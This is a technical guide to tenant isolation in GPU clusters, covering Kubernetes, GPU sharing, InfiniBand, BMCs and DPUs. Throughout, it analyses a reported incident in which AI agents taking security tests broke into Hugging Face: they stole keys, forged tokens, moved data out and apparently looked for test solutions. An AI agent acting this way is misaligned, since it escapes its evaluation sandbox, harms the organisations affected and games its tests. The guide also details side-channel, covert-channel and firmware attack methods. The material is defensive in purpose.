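Kubernetes normally lets every pod connect to every other pod, and often to the internet. This policy blocks all connections to and from the pods in one namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: dataset-workers
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

The administrator then adds policies that allow the connections the pods need. Most pods need DNS, which translates names into addresses, and the pods of a distributed training job need to reach each other. The cluster's network plugin has to support these policies. If it doesn't, Kubernetes accepts them but nothing enforces them, so the administrator should test them with a connection that they should block.

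At Hugging Face, a default-deny policy would have slowed the agents but probably not stopped them. They sent commands through text-sharing sites and more than 100 addresses at a public service for capturing web requests. The policy could have blocked all of these, along with the metadata service and the Kubernetes API server. But the agents also had the worker send results out through Hugging Face's API, to datasets the agents controlled, and the worker probably needed that connection for its normal job.

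Network policies usually don't apply to pods on the node's own network, so they are much less useful once an attacker has root on the node. Standard policies also can't identify destinations by domain name, so if training jobs download packages from public sites, the administrator can allow connections only to an internal mirror or a proxy that checks the destination.

### Separate nodes for untrusted data

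An attacker with root on a node can access every pod there, so pods that process strangers' files should run on their own nodes, with a cloud role that permits very little. The administrator can taint those nodes to keep away any pod without a matching toleration, and use a node selector to keep the dataset workers on them.

This separation depends on restricting who can create pods. The storage driver's role let the agents create any pod, so they could have added the toleration to their own pod or sent it to a different group of nodes.

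Using separate nodes to prepare datasets adds a modest cost, because the work often needs CPUs but not expensive GPUs. A site that wants a stronger boundary can also run each worker in its own virtual machine.

### The 136 keys and the shared credential

Encrypting the stored Secrets would not have protected the 136 keys, because the API server decrypts a Secret for anyone with permission to read it (trackr.live). Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) criticises keeping so many keys together, because one read exposed them all. Each service should have its own Secret and a role that can read only that Secret.

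A VPN key in the same Secret let the agents add devices to the company's internal network 181 times. Tailscale, which makes the VPN, wrote afterwards that workload identity, connection logs and safer defaults could have reduced the risk.

The agents also found a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue valid tokens of their own. A key management service can sign tokens without releasing the key, but trackr.live points out that an attacker who takes over a program allowed to request signatures could still get false tokens signed. A separate signing service should therefore check the user, purpose and lifetime of each token before it is signed.

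Hugging Face is replacing the shared connector credential with one for each cluster. This limits a theft to a single cluster only if the new credentials are not all stored in the same Secret. Each credential should also have a narrow role instead of membership in system:masters.

### What the agents took and what they left alone

According to the timeline summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest that they contained solutions to the cybersecurity tests the agents were taking. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches. They also read an internal database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed it or copied it in bulk.

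The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications (Spaces). Its container images and published packages were also clean. The agents had write access to a few internal code repositories and opened a pull request to test the build system, but none of their changes shipped.

Several controls worked. Delinea lists 84 denied operations against the credential store and cluster keys and says the node's cloud role blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. The production database for Hugging Face's main site accepted connections only from allowlisted addresses, so the agents never reached it.

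Most of this comes from Hugging Face's own investigation. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, provides some independent evidence. Its researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left in public links, and Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings. The paper also reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, so the list of affected customer data doesn't cover everything the agents saw.

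### Detection and the delay

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and they linked the separate signals to one attack. But the system didn't rate the attack as serious enough to page the on-call team, which delayed the response during a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the signals were never connected, but the company's disclosure, which is the better source, says that connecting them revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

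The first automated scan found only about a quarter of the secrets in the captured traffic. The team found the others by working out how the agents had encoded their data. Commercial AI models refused to analyze the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers. A site that plans to use AI in an investigation should choose and test a model it can run itself beforehand.

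Two events on 11 July would have been worth alerting on. The node's AWS credentials were in use from outside addresses by 17:33, five hours before the agents reached the other clusters. Amazon GuardDuty can report this, but it may stop if the activity continues, so the first report deserves an immediate response. The creation of a privileged pod at 19:53 should also have been rare enough to investigate. Elastic's detection rules for this type of attack include both events.

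Token requests are harder to alert on because kubelets make them constantly. trackr.live suggests an alert when a node requests a token for an account with no pod on that node. This alert could have missed the theft at Hugging Face if the storage driver had a pod on the node that made the request. All alerts on Kubernetes activity need the API server's audit log, which Amazon's managed Kubernetes leaves off by default.

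### Old weaknesses at machine speed

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident an operational failure rather than a demonstration of what AI can do. He mainly criticizes OpenAI's test environment, but the events inside Hugging Face support a similar view. Everywan notes that the agents needed no further software vulnerability to get from the first pod to the 136 keys. trackr.live says a person with the shared credential could have taken over the same clusters in a morning.

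Hugging Face and Delinea accept that the weaknesses were ordinary but think attackers' speed makes them matter more. The timeline ends, "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which led nowhere. Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, counts only 271 of them in the phases that reached internal systems. It argues that finding a sequence of small weaknesses that worked together used to be the hard part, and that an AI agent can now test thousands of combinations with little effort.

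The case for new kinds of preventive control is weak. Familiar controls would have blocked or slowed every major step, and the controls that held worked without anyone having to react. A skilled human team could also plausibly have done the same in 13 hours. But Delinea's point is a good reason to fix weaknesses that administrators had tolerated because each seemed hard to exploit alone.

Speed matters more for the response. Deleting the agents' pods would not have removed the agents, because their software restarted itself across the eleven nodes. A site can automatically cut a suspicious pod off from the network and keep it running for investigators. Automatic isolation suits dataset workers, which are easy to replace. In a training job on hundreds of GPUs, isolating a pod over a false alarm could waste hours of work, so paging someone who can decide within minutes is usually better.

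## Separating tenants on shared GPU nodes

At Hugging Face, the pods on each compromised node all belonged to one company. On a shared cluster, a single node may run pods for several teams or customers, so the administrator has to decide how much hardware and software these tenants can share.

### Six levels of separation

Suppose five tenants each run three notebooks that need one GPU apiece, and each node has eight GPUs. The 15 notebooks fit on two shared nodes, with one GPU idle. Giving each tenant its own node takes five nodes and leaves 25 of their 40 GPUs idle.

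| Level | What tenants still share | What one flaw can expose | Idle GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Namespace | API server, nodes, Linux kernel, GPU driver | Through a container escape, every pod on the node. Through an RBAC mistake, other tenants' objects | 1 of 16 |
| Virtual control plane | Nodes, Linux kernel, GPU driver | Through a container escape, every pod on the node | 1 of 16 |
| Dedicated nodes | API server, network, often storage | The tenant's own pods on that node, and perhaps other nodes through the kubelet's credentials | 25 of 40 |
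| Virtual machine around each pod | Physical host, hypervisor, API server | Through a hypervisor flaw, every virtual machine on the host | 1 of 16 |
| Separate cluster | The provider's network and management systems, and physical hosts if the nodes are virtual machines | Through a stolen cluster-admin credential, one tenant | 1 of 16 on shared hosts, otherwise 25 of 40 |
| Bare metal | The provider's network, storage and management systems | Through a flaw in those systems, several tenants' machines | 25 of 40 |

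Kubernetes namespaces separate names and permissions, but pods from different namespaces can still run on the same machine. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* describes the resources a namespace uses as negligible. Namespaces need RBAC, network policies and quotas to be useful, and a quota can limit how many GPUs each team claims. Some objects, such as admission webhooks, apply to the whole cluster and can't belong to a namespace. By default, cluster DNS lets every pod look up services in all namespaces, which can reveal what other tenants run.

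A virtual control plane gives each tenant their own API server and etcd database. A synchronisation program passes the tenant's pods to an underlying cluster, which runs them. Tenants can then install their own operators and webhooks without affecting each other. But the pods still run on shared nodes, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, administrators must deal with threats there separately.

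With dedicated nodes, an attacker who escapes from a container finds only the same tenant's pods on that node. The Kubernetes documentation describes the risk of disclosure as only "slightly lower" than on shared nodes, because a skilled attacker could use the kubelet's permissions to reach other nodes. Dedicated nodes are easier to set up than virtual machines around pods and cause fewer compatibility problems.

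Containers on the same node share its Linux kernel. A container alone is a weak boundary for GPU work, because flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit, such as CVE-2025-23266, have let code inside a container gain root on the host. Two common sandboxed runtimes, Kata Containers and gVisor, add another barrier. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine. If the virtual machine has its own GPU, it also has its own GPU driver, so a flaw in the driver doesn't directly expose the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It still forwards many GPU requests to the host's driver, so it protects less against driver flaws.

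Nanos and colleagues escaped from containers on several providers' systems and gained root on the virtual machines around them. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machines, so the tests don't show whether they could have. Administrators who rely on a sandbox should enforce it with an admission rule, because otherwise users can leave it out of their pods' settings.

AWS's *Tenant Isolation* calls the cluster "the only construct that provides a strong security boundary". With a separate cluster for each tenant, credentials stolen from one tenant's node don't work on anyone else's cluster. The main drawback is having to run and upgrade many control planes, although a managed service can do part of this work.

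On bare metal, the tenant rents whole machines without a hypervisor and usually has root on them. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI labs choose this arrangement and generally give the provider only read access to the labs' systems. The provider has to clean the firmware as well as the disks before another customer gets the machine.

The order in the table is approximate. Dedicated nodes protect better against hardware leaks than virtual machines on a shared host do, but virtual machines make it harder to reach the host and its kubelet credentials. A provider that runs strangers' code can use both.

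### How a pod gets a GPU

With a device plugin, the user's manifest requests only a number of GPUs, such as `nvidia.com/gpu: 1`, and the scheduler treats a node's GPUs as identical. The kubelet on the chosen node picks the GPU, and the plugin returns the device files and settings that the container needs.

Kubernetes doesn't limit a pod's share of a GPU's processing time, as it can for a CPU. SentinelOne also warns that an attacker with access to the kubelet's plugin socket could register a false plugin. The plugin could advertise GPUs that don't exist, or report too few so that the attacker can use the rest for mining. Ordinary pods should therefore not have access to the node's plugin directory, and the Baseline security level already prevents them from mounting it.

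Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer method that became stable in Kubernetes 1.34, lets users describe the device they need. A driver on each node publishes a list of the node's devices and their properties. The user creates a ResourceClaim, for example for a GPU with at least 40 GB of memory. The scheduler chooses a specific device and records it in the claim, and the kubelet then calls the driver to prepare that device for the pod.

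The claim makes it easier to find out which pod had which GPU, but it also lets several pods in a namespace share a GPU by using the same claim. A claim can also request administrator access, which is meant for monitoring, to a GPU that is already in use. Kubernetes allows this only in namespaces with a special label, so tenants shouldn't have permission to change their namespace's labels.

Neither method isolates two programs that end up on the same GPU. That depends on how the GPU itself divides its memory and processors.

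### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

Programs can share an NVIDIA GPU in three main ways. Time-slicing lets programs take turns. Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time through a shared server process. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into smaller GPUs, each with its own processors and memory.

| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory isolation | Separate addresses, but no reserved memory | Separate addresses, with optional limits on memory use | A fixed share of memory, enforced by hardware |
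| Fault isolation | None guaranteed | A fatal fault normally stops every program on the GPU | A fault normally stays within one instance |
| Side channels | Shared caches and the timing of turns | Shared caches and processors | Fewer, but researchers have found several |
| Maximum per GPU | Chosen by the administrator | 60 program contexts by default | 7 instances |

NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation. No pod has a reserved share of GPU memory, so one pod can fill it and cause the others to fail. One program still can't simply read another's memory, because each normally has its own address space on the GPU. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* recommends the method for light inference and data preparation that don't need full isolation.

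Time-slicing also makes misuse harder to trace, because NVIDIA's usual monitoring exporter can't attribute GPU metrics to individual containers in this mode.

MPS suits small programs that can't keep a GPU busy on their own. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, MPS clients have fully isolated address spaces, but a fatal fault in one can stop the others. Suppose program A uses GPU 0, B uses GPUs 0 and 1, and C uses GPU 1. A fatal fault in A stops all three, because B connects the two GPUs. The MPS server accepts no new programs on those GPUs until all three have exited. A malicious tenant could therefore interrupt the others repeatedly by running a program designed to cause fatal faults.

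By default, an MPS server accepts only programs that run under the same UID as the server. A multi-user mode removes this restriction, but NVIDIA warns that it also drops isolation between users. The UID check may not help much on Kubernetes, since many containers run as UID 0 no matter who owns them.

Newer software reduces the fault problem. From driver r610, MPS can partly isolate errors if the administrator gives each program its own fixed set of processors, though programs then can't borrow idle processors from each other (NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*). *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) modifies NVIDIA's open-source driver module to stop only the program that caused a memory fault. An earlier study cited in the paper classed 94% of GPU faults as memory faults. For faults in the processors themselves, a standby copy of a language model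 restored service in 355 milliseconds. The work is promising for reliability but doesn't address side channels.

MIG is the best of the three for tenants who don't trust each other because each instance has its own processors, cache sections and memory channels. If an administrator time-slices a MIG instance, however, the programs sharing it are not isolated from each other. Kubernetes adds "-SHARED" to the product label of time-sliced GPUs by default, which helps users identify them.

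### An eight-GPU node in numbers

On a node with eight 80 GB NVIDIA H100 GPUs, MIG can split each GPU into seven instances, for a total of 56 slices. Each slice has about 10 GB, so together they use about 560 of the node's 640 GB. A notebook that tries to use 15 GB on its slice runs out of memory without affecting the other 55 slices.

The administrator can also set time-slicing to seven replicas per GPU. Kubernetes again reports 56 GPUs, but time-slicing does not partition each GPU's memory among its replicas. If one notebook takes 74 GB, the other six on that GPU must share the remaining 6 GB.

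Processing time can be just as uneven, because the GPU divides it equally among processes rather than pods. If six pods run one process each and a seventh runs six, the seventh gets half of the GPU's time. A pod that requests two replicas isn't guaranteed a larger share.

MIG's fixed slice sizes can waste capacity. An inference job that needs 12 GB doesn't fit in a 10 GB slice, so it needs a 20 GB one, and each GPU has room for four of those. An eight-GPU node can therefore run 32 such jobs with MIG, compared with 48 if six jobs share each GPU through time-slicing, and eight if each job gets a whole GPU.

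In this example, isolating tenants' memory reduces the node's capacity by a third, which is reasonable where one tenant's mistake could stop another's service. But Liu and colleagues point out that administrators must drain running work before they change the slice sizes. MIG is therefore inconvenient if tenants' needs change several times a day.

### Data left in GPU memory

SentinelOne warns that one pod may be able to read data another left in GPU memory if nothing clears the memory between them, but it reports no test of this. Stronger evidence comes from LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. On some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs, the flaw let a program read data another had left in a small, fast memory area on the chip. Trail of Bits used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's responses, but found that the NVIDIA GPUs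 it tested were not affected.

LeftoverLocals shows that separate processes don't always stop one tenant from reading another's old data, and that the risk depends on the hardware and driver. It doesn't show that a typical NVIDIA cluster has this leak. A provider should reset a GPU before giving it to another tenant. A reset stops every program on the GPU, so it isn't practical while other tenants are still using MIG instances there.

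### Side channels between MIG instances

A side channel reveals information indirectly, for example through small delays on shared hardware. Several recent side-channel attacks work between MIG instances even though neither tenant can read the other's memory.

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a timing side channel between GPU instances on the H100 and H200. When a program starts a new task on the GPU, the hardware issues a memory barrier, which keeps memory operations in order. The barrier slightly delays certain operations in other instances. An attacker can measure those delays and recognise the pattern of tasks in another tenant's language model.

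The researchers identified which of 20 models was running, with an F1 score of about 94% (F1 combines missed and false identifications). For one small model, they also determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. Answer length can be a clue to the type of work, since a summary usually has a long input and a short output.

These results came from conditions that favoured the attacker. The model handled one request at a time, and only the attacker and victim were using the GPU. A busy service that processes requests in batches would reveal much less about each one. The side-channel attack didn't work on the older A100 and A30, where starting a task doesn't trigger the barrier.

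A second attack targets the GH200, which combines an NVIDIA processor and GPU in one module. The module moves frequently used data from the processor's memory to the GPU's. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that all MIG instances share the counters that control these moves. They estimated the number of tokens a small model had processed with an average error of 4.6, in a test of only 20 prompts. They could also tell apart programs that a neighbour ran only on the processor.

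NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers correctly replied that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. But the leak is coarse, as NVIDIA said, and the attack recovered neither the text of the prompts nor the model's weights.

Two programs that cooperate can also use the counters to send data secretly, at about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, a 100 GB checkpoint would take almost three years to copy, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. This channel matters if an attacker already has code in the victim's instance and a network policy prevents that code from sending data out.

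Putting tenants in separate virtual machines doesn't remove the risk of information leaking between them if the machines share a GPU. NVIDIA's vGPU software allows this sharing, and NVIDIA says hardware controls protect each machine's memory. But in a 2026 NDSS paper, Jin, Guo and Zhang used a shared address cache to identify websites that the user of another virtual machine was visiting. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite an attack called MIGraine that works between MIG instances in separate vGPUs.

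Rowhammer attacks, which repeatedly access some memory cells until neighbouring ones change, could do more damage. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite two, GPUBreach and GeForge, that use such changes to corrupt a GPU's page tables and gain higher privileges. The first Rowhammer attack on GPUs targeted GDDR memory, whereas the H100 uses HBM, so administrators should check which memory their GPUs have before applying these results to a training cluster. Error correction helps, but a later attack, GPUThor, caused exploitable changes despite it.

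### Separate GPUs in the same server

Tenants who each have a whole GPU may still share other parts of the server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a signal between two GPUs with no NVLink connection. When one GPU transfers data to or from the server's main memory, a program on the other can detect the resulting delay. Placing the tenants on separate memory controllers removes this shared component. *NVBleed* (2025) reports that an attacker can observe NVLink traffic between other GPUs, even from a different virtual machine, although the tests used the much older P100 and V100 GPUs.

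Giving each tenant whole nodes removes all the leaks that depend on a shared server. For most tenants, that protection alone doesn't justify leaving many GPUs idle, because attackers gain far more from misconfigured permissions and old software than from timing patterns.

### A provider that ran vCluster on shared nodes

One of the clusters that Nanos and colleagues tested in 2026 had much simpler weaknesses. The provider used vCluster, an open-source program for virtual control planes, but placed different customers' pods on the same nodes. According to the testers, vCluster's documentation tells providers to separate customers with private nodes. But vCluster's *Understanding Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy* promotes the product as combining control-plane isolation with shared infrastructure, which a provider could easily misunderstand.

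The testers first noticed that they could see other tenants' namespace names and details of the physical hosts. They then found three more serious problems:

- All the software installed on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the GPU operator that served every tenant.
- The cluster had no working default-deny network policy.
- The kubelet on every node had a public address.

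Together, these gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code there. They developed one in an afternoon. To avoid attacking a real customer, they had the provider create a second tenant, then ran code in it from the first.

One of the real tenants sold access to AI models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the models' answers. If a user's coding agent ran commands from those answers without asking for approval, the attacker could also have taken over the user's computer. Over a few months, the provider fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

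The virtual control planes did little to prevent this, because the weaknesses were on the nodes and network underneath. Private nodes would have removed the shared kernel, but the provider would still have needed to update the software and block public access to the kubelets.

SemiAnalysis benefits from attention to security failures because it sells research and publishes ratings of the 25 providers whose 32 clusters it tested, and its article promotes the next edition of those ratings. The demonstration between two tenants is still good evidence that this design can fail, especially since the provider then fixed it. It reveals little about how often providers make the same mistakes, and the 25 providers were companies that had given SemiAnalysis a cluster to test.

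### Teams and paying customers

Nanos and colleagues tell providers to stop using namespaces to separate tenants on shared nodes, and to stop relying on containers alone. The Kubernetes project is less strict. It describes sharing a cluster between teams as common and says that such teams often have some trust in each other, but it still considers RBAC, quotas and network policies essential for them.

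The two recommendations mostly concern different tenants. A neocloud's customers are strangers who can run any code, and one of them may have rented GPUs to attack the others. Colleagues are more likely to cause harm by accident, and their employer can discipline them, so namespaces on shared nodes are a reasonable choice for them.

Trust between colleagues doesn't help if an outsider steals one of their passwords. The administrator should therefore ask what an attacker could do with the least careful team's account. If the attacker could steal unreleased model weights, the team that owns them needs at least its own nodes, even within one company.

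| Tenants | Separation | GPU sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of one team who already share their data | One namespace | Time-slicing or MPS |
| Teams in one organisation with ordinary data | A namespace for each team, with RBAC, quotas and default-deny network policies | MIG for small jobs, whole GPUs for large ones |
| Trusted teams that need their own operators or webhooks | A virtual control plane for each team | MIG or whole GPUs |
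| A team with unreleased weights or strictly licensed data | Dedicated nodes, or a separate cluster if theft would be serious | Whole nodes |
| Outsiders who upload code or data but can't use the Kubernetes API | A virtual machine around each pod, on nodes reserved for this work | Whole GPUs |
| Customers with small jobs who need the Kubernetes API | A separate cluster for each customer, with virtual machines as nodes | Whole GPUs, or whole nodes if activity patterns are sensitive |
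| Customers who train large models or need root on the hardware | Bare metal, with a separate cluster for each customer | Whole nodes |

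## Isolating the interconnect, management network and monitoring

Customers who rent bare metal and run separate clusters still share the provider's network, storage and management systems. Someone with root on one rented machine may be able to reach another customer's machines through these systems without sending a request to either customer's scheduler. Correct Slurm limits and Kubernetes permissions don't prevent this.

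A GPU cluster can have several networks that need isolating. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* lists Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, each with its own isolation mechanism that administrators configure and verify separately. The document is part of the documentation for NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), which manages bare-metal machines for many tenants. When a tenant leaves, NICo waits until the machine has been removed from that tenant's partitions on every network before it reports the rental as deleted.

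In their 2026 tests, Nanos and colleagues saw information about other tenants through InfiniBand, server management controllers, storage and monitoring dashboards. They don't report how many of the 32 clusters had each problem, so the cases below show what can go wrong but not how often.

### InfiniBand keys

InfiniBand is a fast network that connects the GPU nodes of many training clusters. A central program called the subnet manager configures every port and switch. NVIDIA's version usually runs as part of Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the network's keys are access tokens and play no part in encryption. Three of them matter most for separating tenants:

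| Key | What it controls |
| --- | --- |
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which nodes can exchange data |
| Management key (M_Key) | Who can change a port's configuration and, at the strictest level, who can read it |
| Subnet-administration key (SA_Key) | Which requests to the network's central directory count as trusted |

A P_Key is a 16-bit number. The lower 15 bits identify the partition, and the top bit shows whether the node is a full or limited member. The hardware accepts a packet only if both nodes have the same partition number and at least one is a full member.

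Every InfiniBand network has a default partition, through which the subnet manager communicates with the nodes. Full members of this partition have the key 0xffff, and limited members have 0x7fff. If the tenants' nodes are all limited members, they can reach the manager but not each other. But UFM makes nodes full members unless the administrator sets `default_membership = limited`, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines*.

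### 532 hostnames and 80 nodes

On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider had created a partition for them but left the default partition key, 0xffff, active. When they queried the network's directory, they saw 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers' names. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key.

NVIDIA's documentation suggests a better fix. The provider should keep the default partition, which the subnet manager needs, but make the tenants' nodes limited members of it. Changing the SA_Key alone would not stop such a listing, because the directory also answers requests without a key. The `sa_enhanced_trust_model` setting, described in NVIDIA's *Security Features*, limits these requests to a few types but is off by default. When it is on, a node can ask for the route between two named points but not for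 a list of the whole network.

On another provider's cluster, the testers' four nodes could not reach one another over InfiniBand, but standard diagnostic tools found 80 nodes on the network. The four nodes were full members of both their own partition and the default one, and the provider had not set an M_Key. The provider said it had not finished commissioning the cluster because it was rushing to hand over the machines.

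The missing M_Key explains the 80 visible nodes better than the partition settings, which Nanos and colleagues blame for both symptoms. NVIDIA says that the hardware doesn't enforce P_Keys on the packets used to manage the network. Tools such as ibnetdiscover use those packets, so correct partitions would not have hidden the other nodes. Full membership of the default partition was a separate and more serious problem, since it should have let the testers' nodes exchange data with every other node in that partition. The testers don't report trying this. The memberships they describe also don't explain why their own nodes couldn't communicate, because two full members of a partition normally can.

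After SemiAnalysis first published a finding about visible endpoints, a provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or rephrase the sentence. The team said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025, which supports the finding.

### Settings for a shared InfiniBand network

The M_Key has several protection levels. At level 1, a host can read a port's configuration without the key but needs the key to change it. At level 2, a host needs the key for both. NVIDIA recommends level 2 with a different key for each port. Diagnostic tools then need the right key too, so the provider should test its monitoring before making the change. UFM can overwrite the key settings in `opensm.conf` when it starts, so the administrator should set them in UFM's configuration file, `gv.cfg`.

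On bare metal, the provider can also configure the network adapter's firmware to block management packets from the host. NVIDIA's Secure Host feature stops a tenant with root access from undoing this setting.

Whoever controls UFM controls every partition. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* gives the default administrator password as 123456, so the provider must change it and keep tenants away from UFM's web interface. The runbook also requires administrators of multi-tenant sites to enable limited default membership, M_Key level 2 and the stricter directory setting.

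NVIDIA says that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" and now offers profiles that configure them with one click. The Bare Metal Cloud profile provides partition isolation. Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds the management keys, the stricter directory rules and limits on request rates, and providers whose tenants have root should choose it. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes tenants as "cryptographically" separated, which contradicts its security guide. Tenants who need encrypted traffic have to arrange that separately.

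Partitions also need regular checks, because memberships change whenever a machine moves between tenants. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* explains that NICo compares the actual memberships with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. NICo raises a security alert if a managed port is a full member of the default partition, and it blocks a machine from reuse until the machine has left its old partitions.

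### Server management controllers

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to turn the server on, open its console, choose what it boots and update its firmware. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, and it keeps running while the server is off. Security software on the server can't inspect it. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that responsibility for BMCs can fall between infrastructure and security teams.

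The usual advice is to put BMCs on a separate management network. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* requires one for NICo, which also replaces the BMCs' factory passwords. NVIDIA lists BMCs among the resources that no tenant may access and uses network rules to block tenants from management networks.

A separate network doesn't fully protect a BMC from the server it manages. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes internal channels between the two that require no BMC password. On OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, a root user on the server gets administrator rights to the BMC through one of these channels and can add accounts or change passwords. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts the channel, but the administrator has to turn it on. Lenovo lets the administrator choose the channel's access level, and HPE's controllers have a similar automatic login as a product feature.

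A bare-metal tenant could therefore take control of their own machine's BMC and use it to attack other BMCs on the management network. *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, from Moore's company, runZero, says this two-way trust "undermines network segmentation". The provider should restrict the commands a server can send to its BMC and block connections between BMCs. It should also check that each BMC uses its dedicated network port, because some can share the server's port, which puts them on the tenant's network.

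Many BMCs still support IPMI, an old management protocol with known design flaws. The BMC sends a value computed from the user's password before the user has proved that they know it. An attacker who knows a username can use this value to test password guesses on another machine without triggering a lockout. In Moore's 2026 scan of the public internet, 40,634 hosts answered IPMI requests. Of these, 59% gave out such a value, 19% accepted a login with no username, and 697 completed a session without a password. These figures cover servers of all kinds, so they don't show how many GPU clusters have the same weaknesses.

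The first flaw is part of the IPMI specification, so the best fix is to turn off IPMI over the network and use Redfish, a newer interface. NICo communicates with BMCs only through Redfish, but its setup guide describes a single host BMC credential that NICo applies to every host. IPMI requires a BMC to store passwords in recoverable form, so an attacker who extracts this password from one BMC could try it on all the others. A different password for each machine would limit the damage.

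Reinstalling a server's operating system or replacing its disks doesn't clean the BMC, because its firmware and accounts are stored on a separate chip. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that altered BMC firmware could remain on a bare-metal cloud server and affect the next customer. Updating the firmware may not remove malware either. iLOBleed, found on HPE controllers in 2021, simulated the update and stayed in place. Binarly has since described two Supermicro flaws that let attackers install persistent firmware. Eclypsium and Binarly have a commercial interest in these findings because they sell firmware security products, but CISA confirmed in June 2025 that attackers were exploiting a BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085. None of these sources documents a tenant who used a BMC to attack another tenant's GPU machines.

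### Network cards with their own computer

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Providers often use NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs to enforce each tenant's virtual network and firewall rules on the card, so that a tenant with root on the server can't change them.

Isolation rules enforced on a network card fail if the server can control the card. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* states that BlueField DPUs ship in a mode that trusts the host. In this mode, the server's administrator can update the card's firmware and reach its processors through the RShim interface. That is reasonable when a company's own staff manage both the server and the card, but a bare-metal tenant administers the server and could use RShim to install a new operating system on the card and remove the rules that confine them.

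Nanos and colleagues looked for RShim on machines from a handful of providers and found it on at least one. They don't report using it to take over the card. They suggest that RShim could be used directly to exploit CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a BlueField management interface, but acknowledge that NVIDIA's advisory doesn't name RShim as the affected component.

Zero-trust mode solves the main problem. It can disable RShim, restrict firmware changes from the server and stop the server from taking ownership of the card's ports. Administrators can set these restrictions individually, so they should check each one. The server can't turn the mode on or off. The provider has to do that from the card or through a BMC, then restart the machine. NICo, NVIDIA's software for shared clusters, takes this approach, and its *Overview* gives "The machine is untrustworthy" as the first principle.

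BlueField SuperNICs, a related product, normally run with their processors inactive. By default, root on the server can switch them to DPU mode, so the provider should lock that option as well.

When a provider reinstalls a server for its next customer, the DPU keeps its firmware and operating system, because neither is on the server's disks. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling both between tenants. NICo doesn't do this by default. NVIDIA's *DPU Lifecycle Management* says NICo reinstalls the DPU automatically only when the network firmware is the wrong version. Its *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* includes checks of restricted mode and firmware versions, but sites whose policy requires reinstalling the firmware must do so manually.

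NVIDIA's approach is defensible if zero-trust mode was on throughout the previous rental. If it was off, a version check is weak evidence, because altered firmware could report the expected version. In that case, the provider should reinstall the card's software before anyone else gets the machine. BlueField-3's own BMC keeps a clean image for this purpose, according to NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning*.

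### Open storage networks

Nanos and colleagues also found that some storage servers didn't enforce access rules correctly, and that some customers could reach the physical network underneath their virtual ones. This is especially dangerous with NFS in its default mode, because a tenant with root could read another tenant's files by claiming the owner's UID.

The provider should make each tenant's storage reachable only from that tenant's virtual network and have the storage server enforce the same restriction. If the network rule fails, the server can still refuse the connection.

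### A dashboard with a key to everyone's data

One provider gave the testers a dashboard in Grafana, a program that displays measurements as charts. The dashboard showed their four-node Slurm cluster and, by mistake, another tenant's machine. After the provider corrected the display, the testers discovered that the dashboard's key could still read every tenant's data in Prometheus, the database behind it.

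With that key, the testers could see:

- Slurm project names
- Kubernetes pod names and the number of pods in each namespace
- GPU use, including which GPUs were idle
- how much storage each directory used
- request counts and response times for language models
- measurements from firewalls and switches
- the customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs

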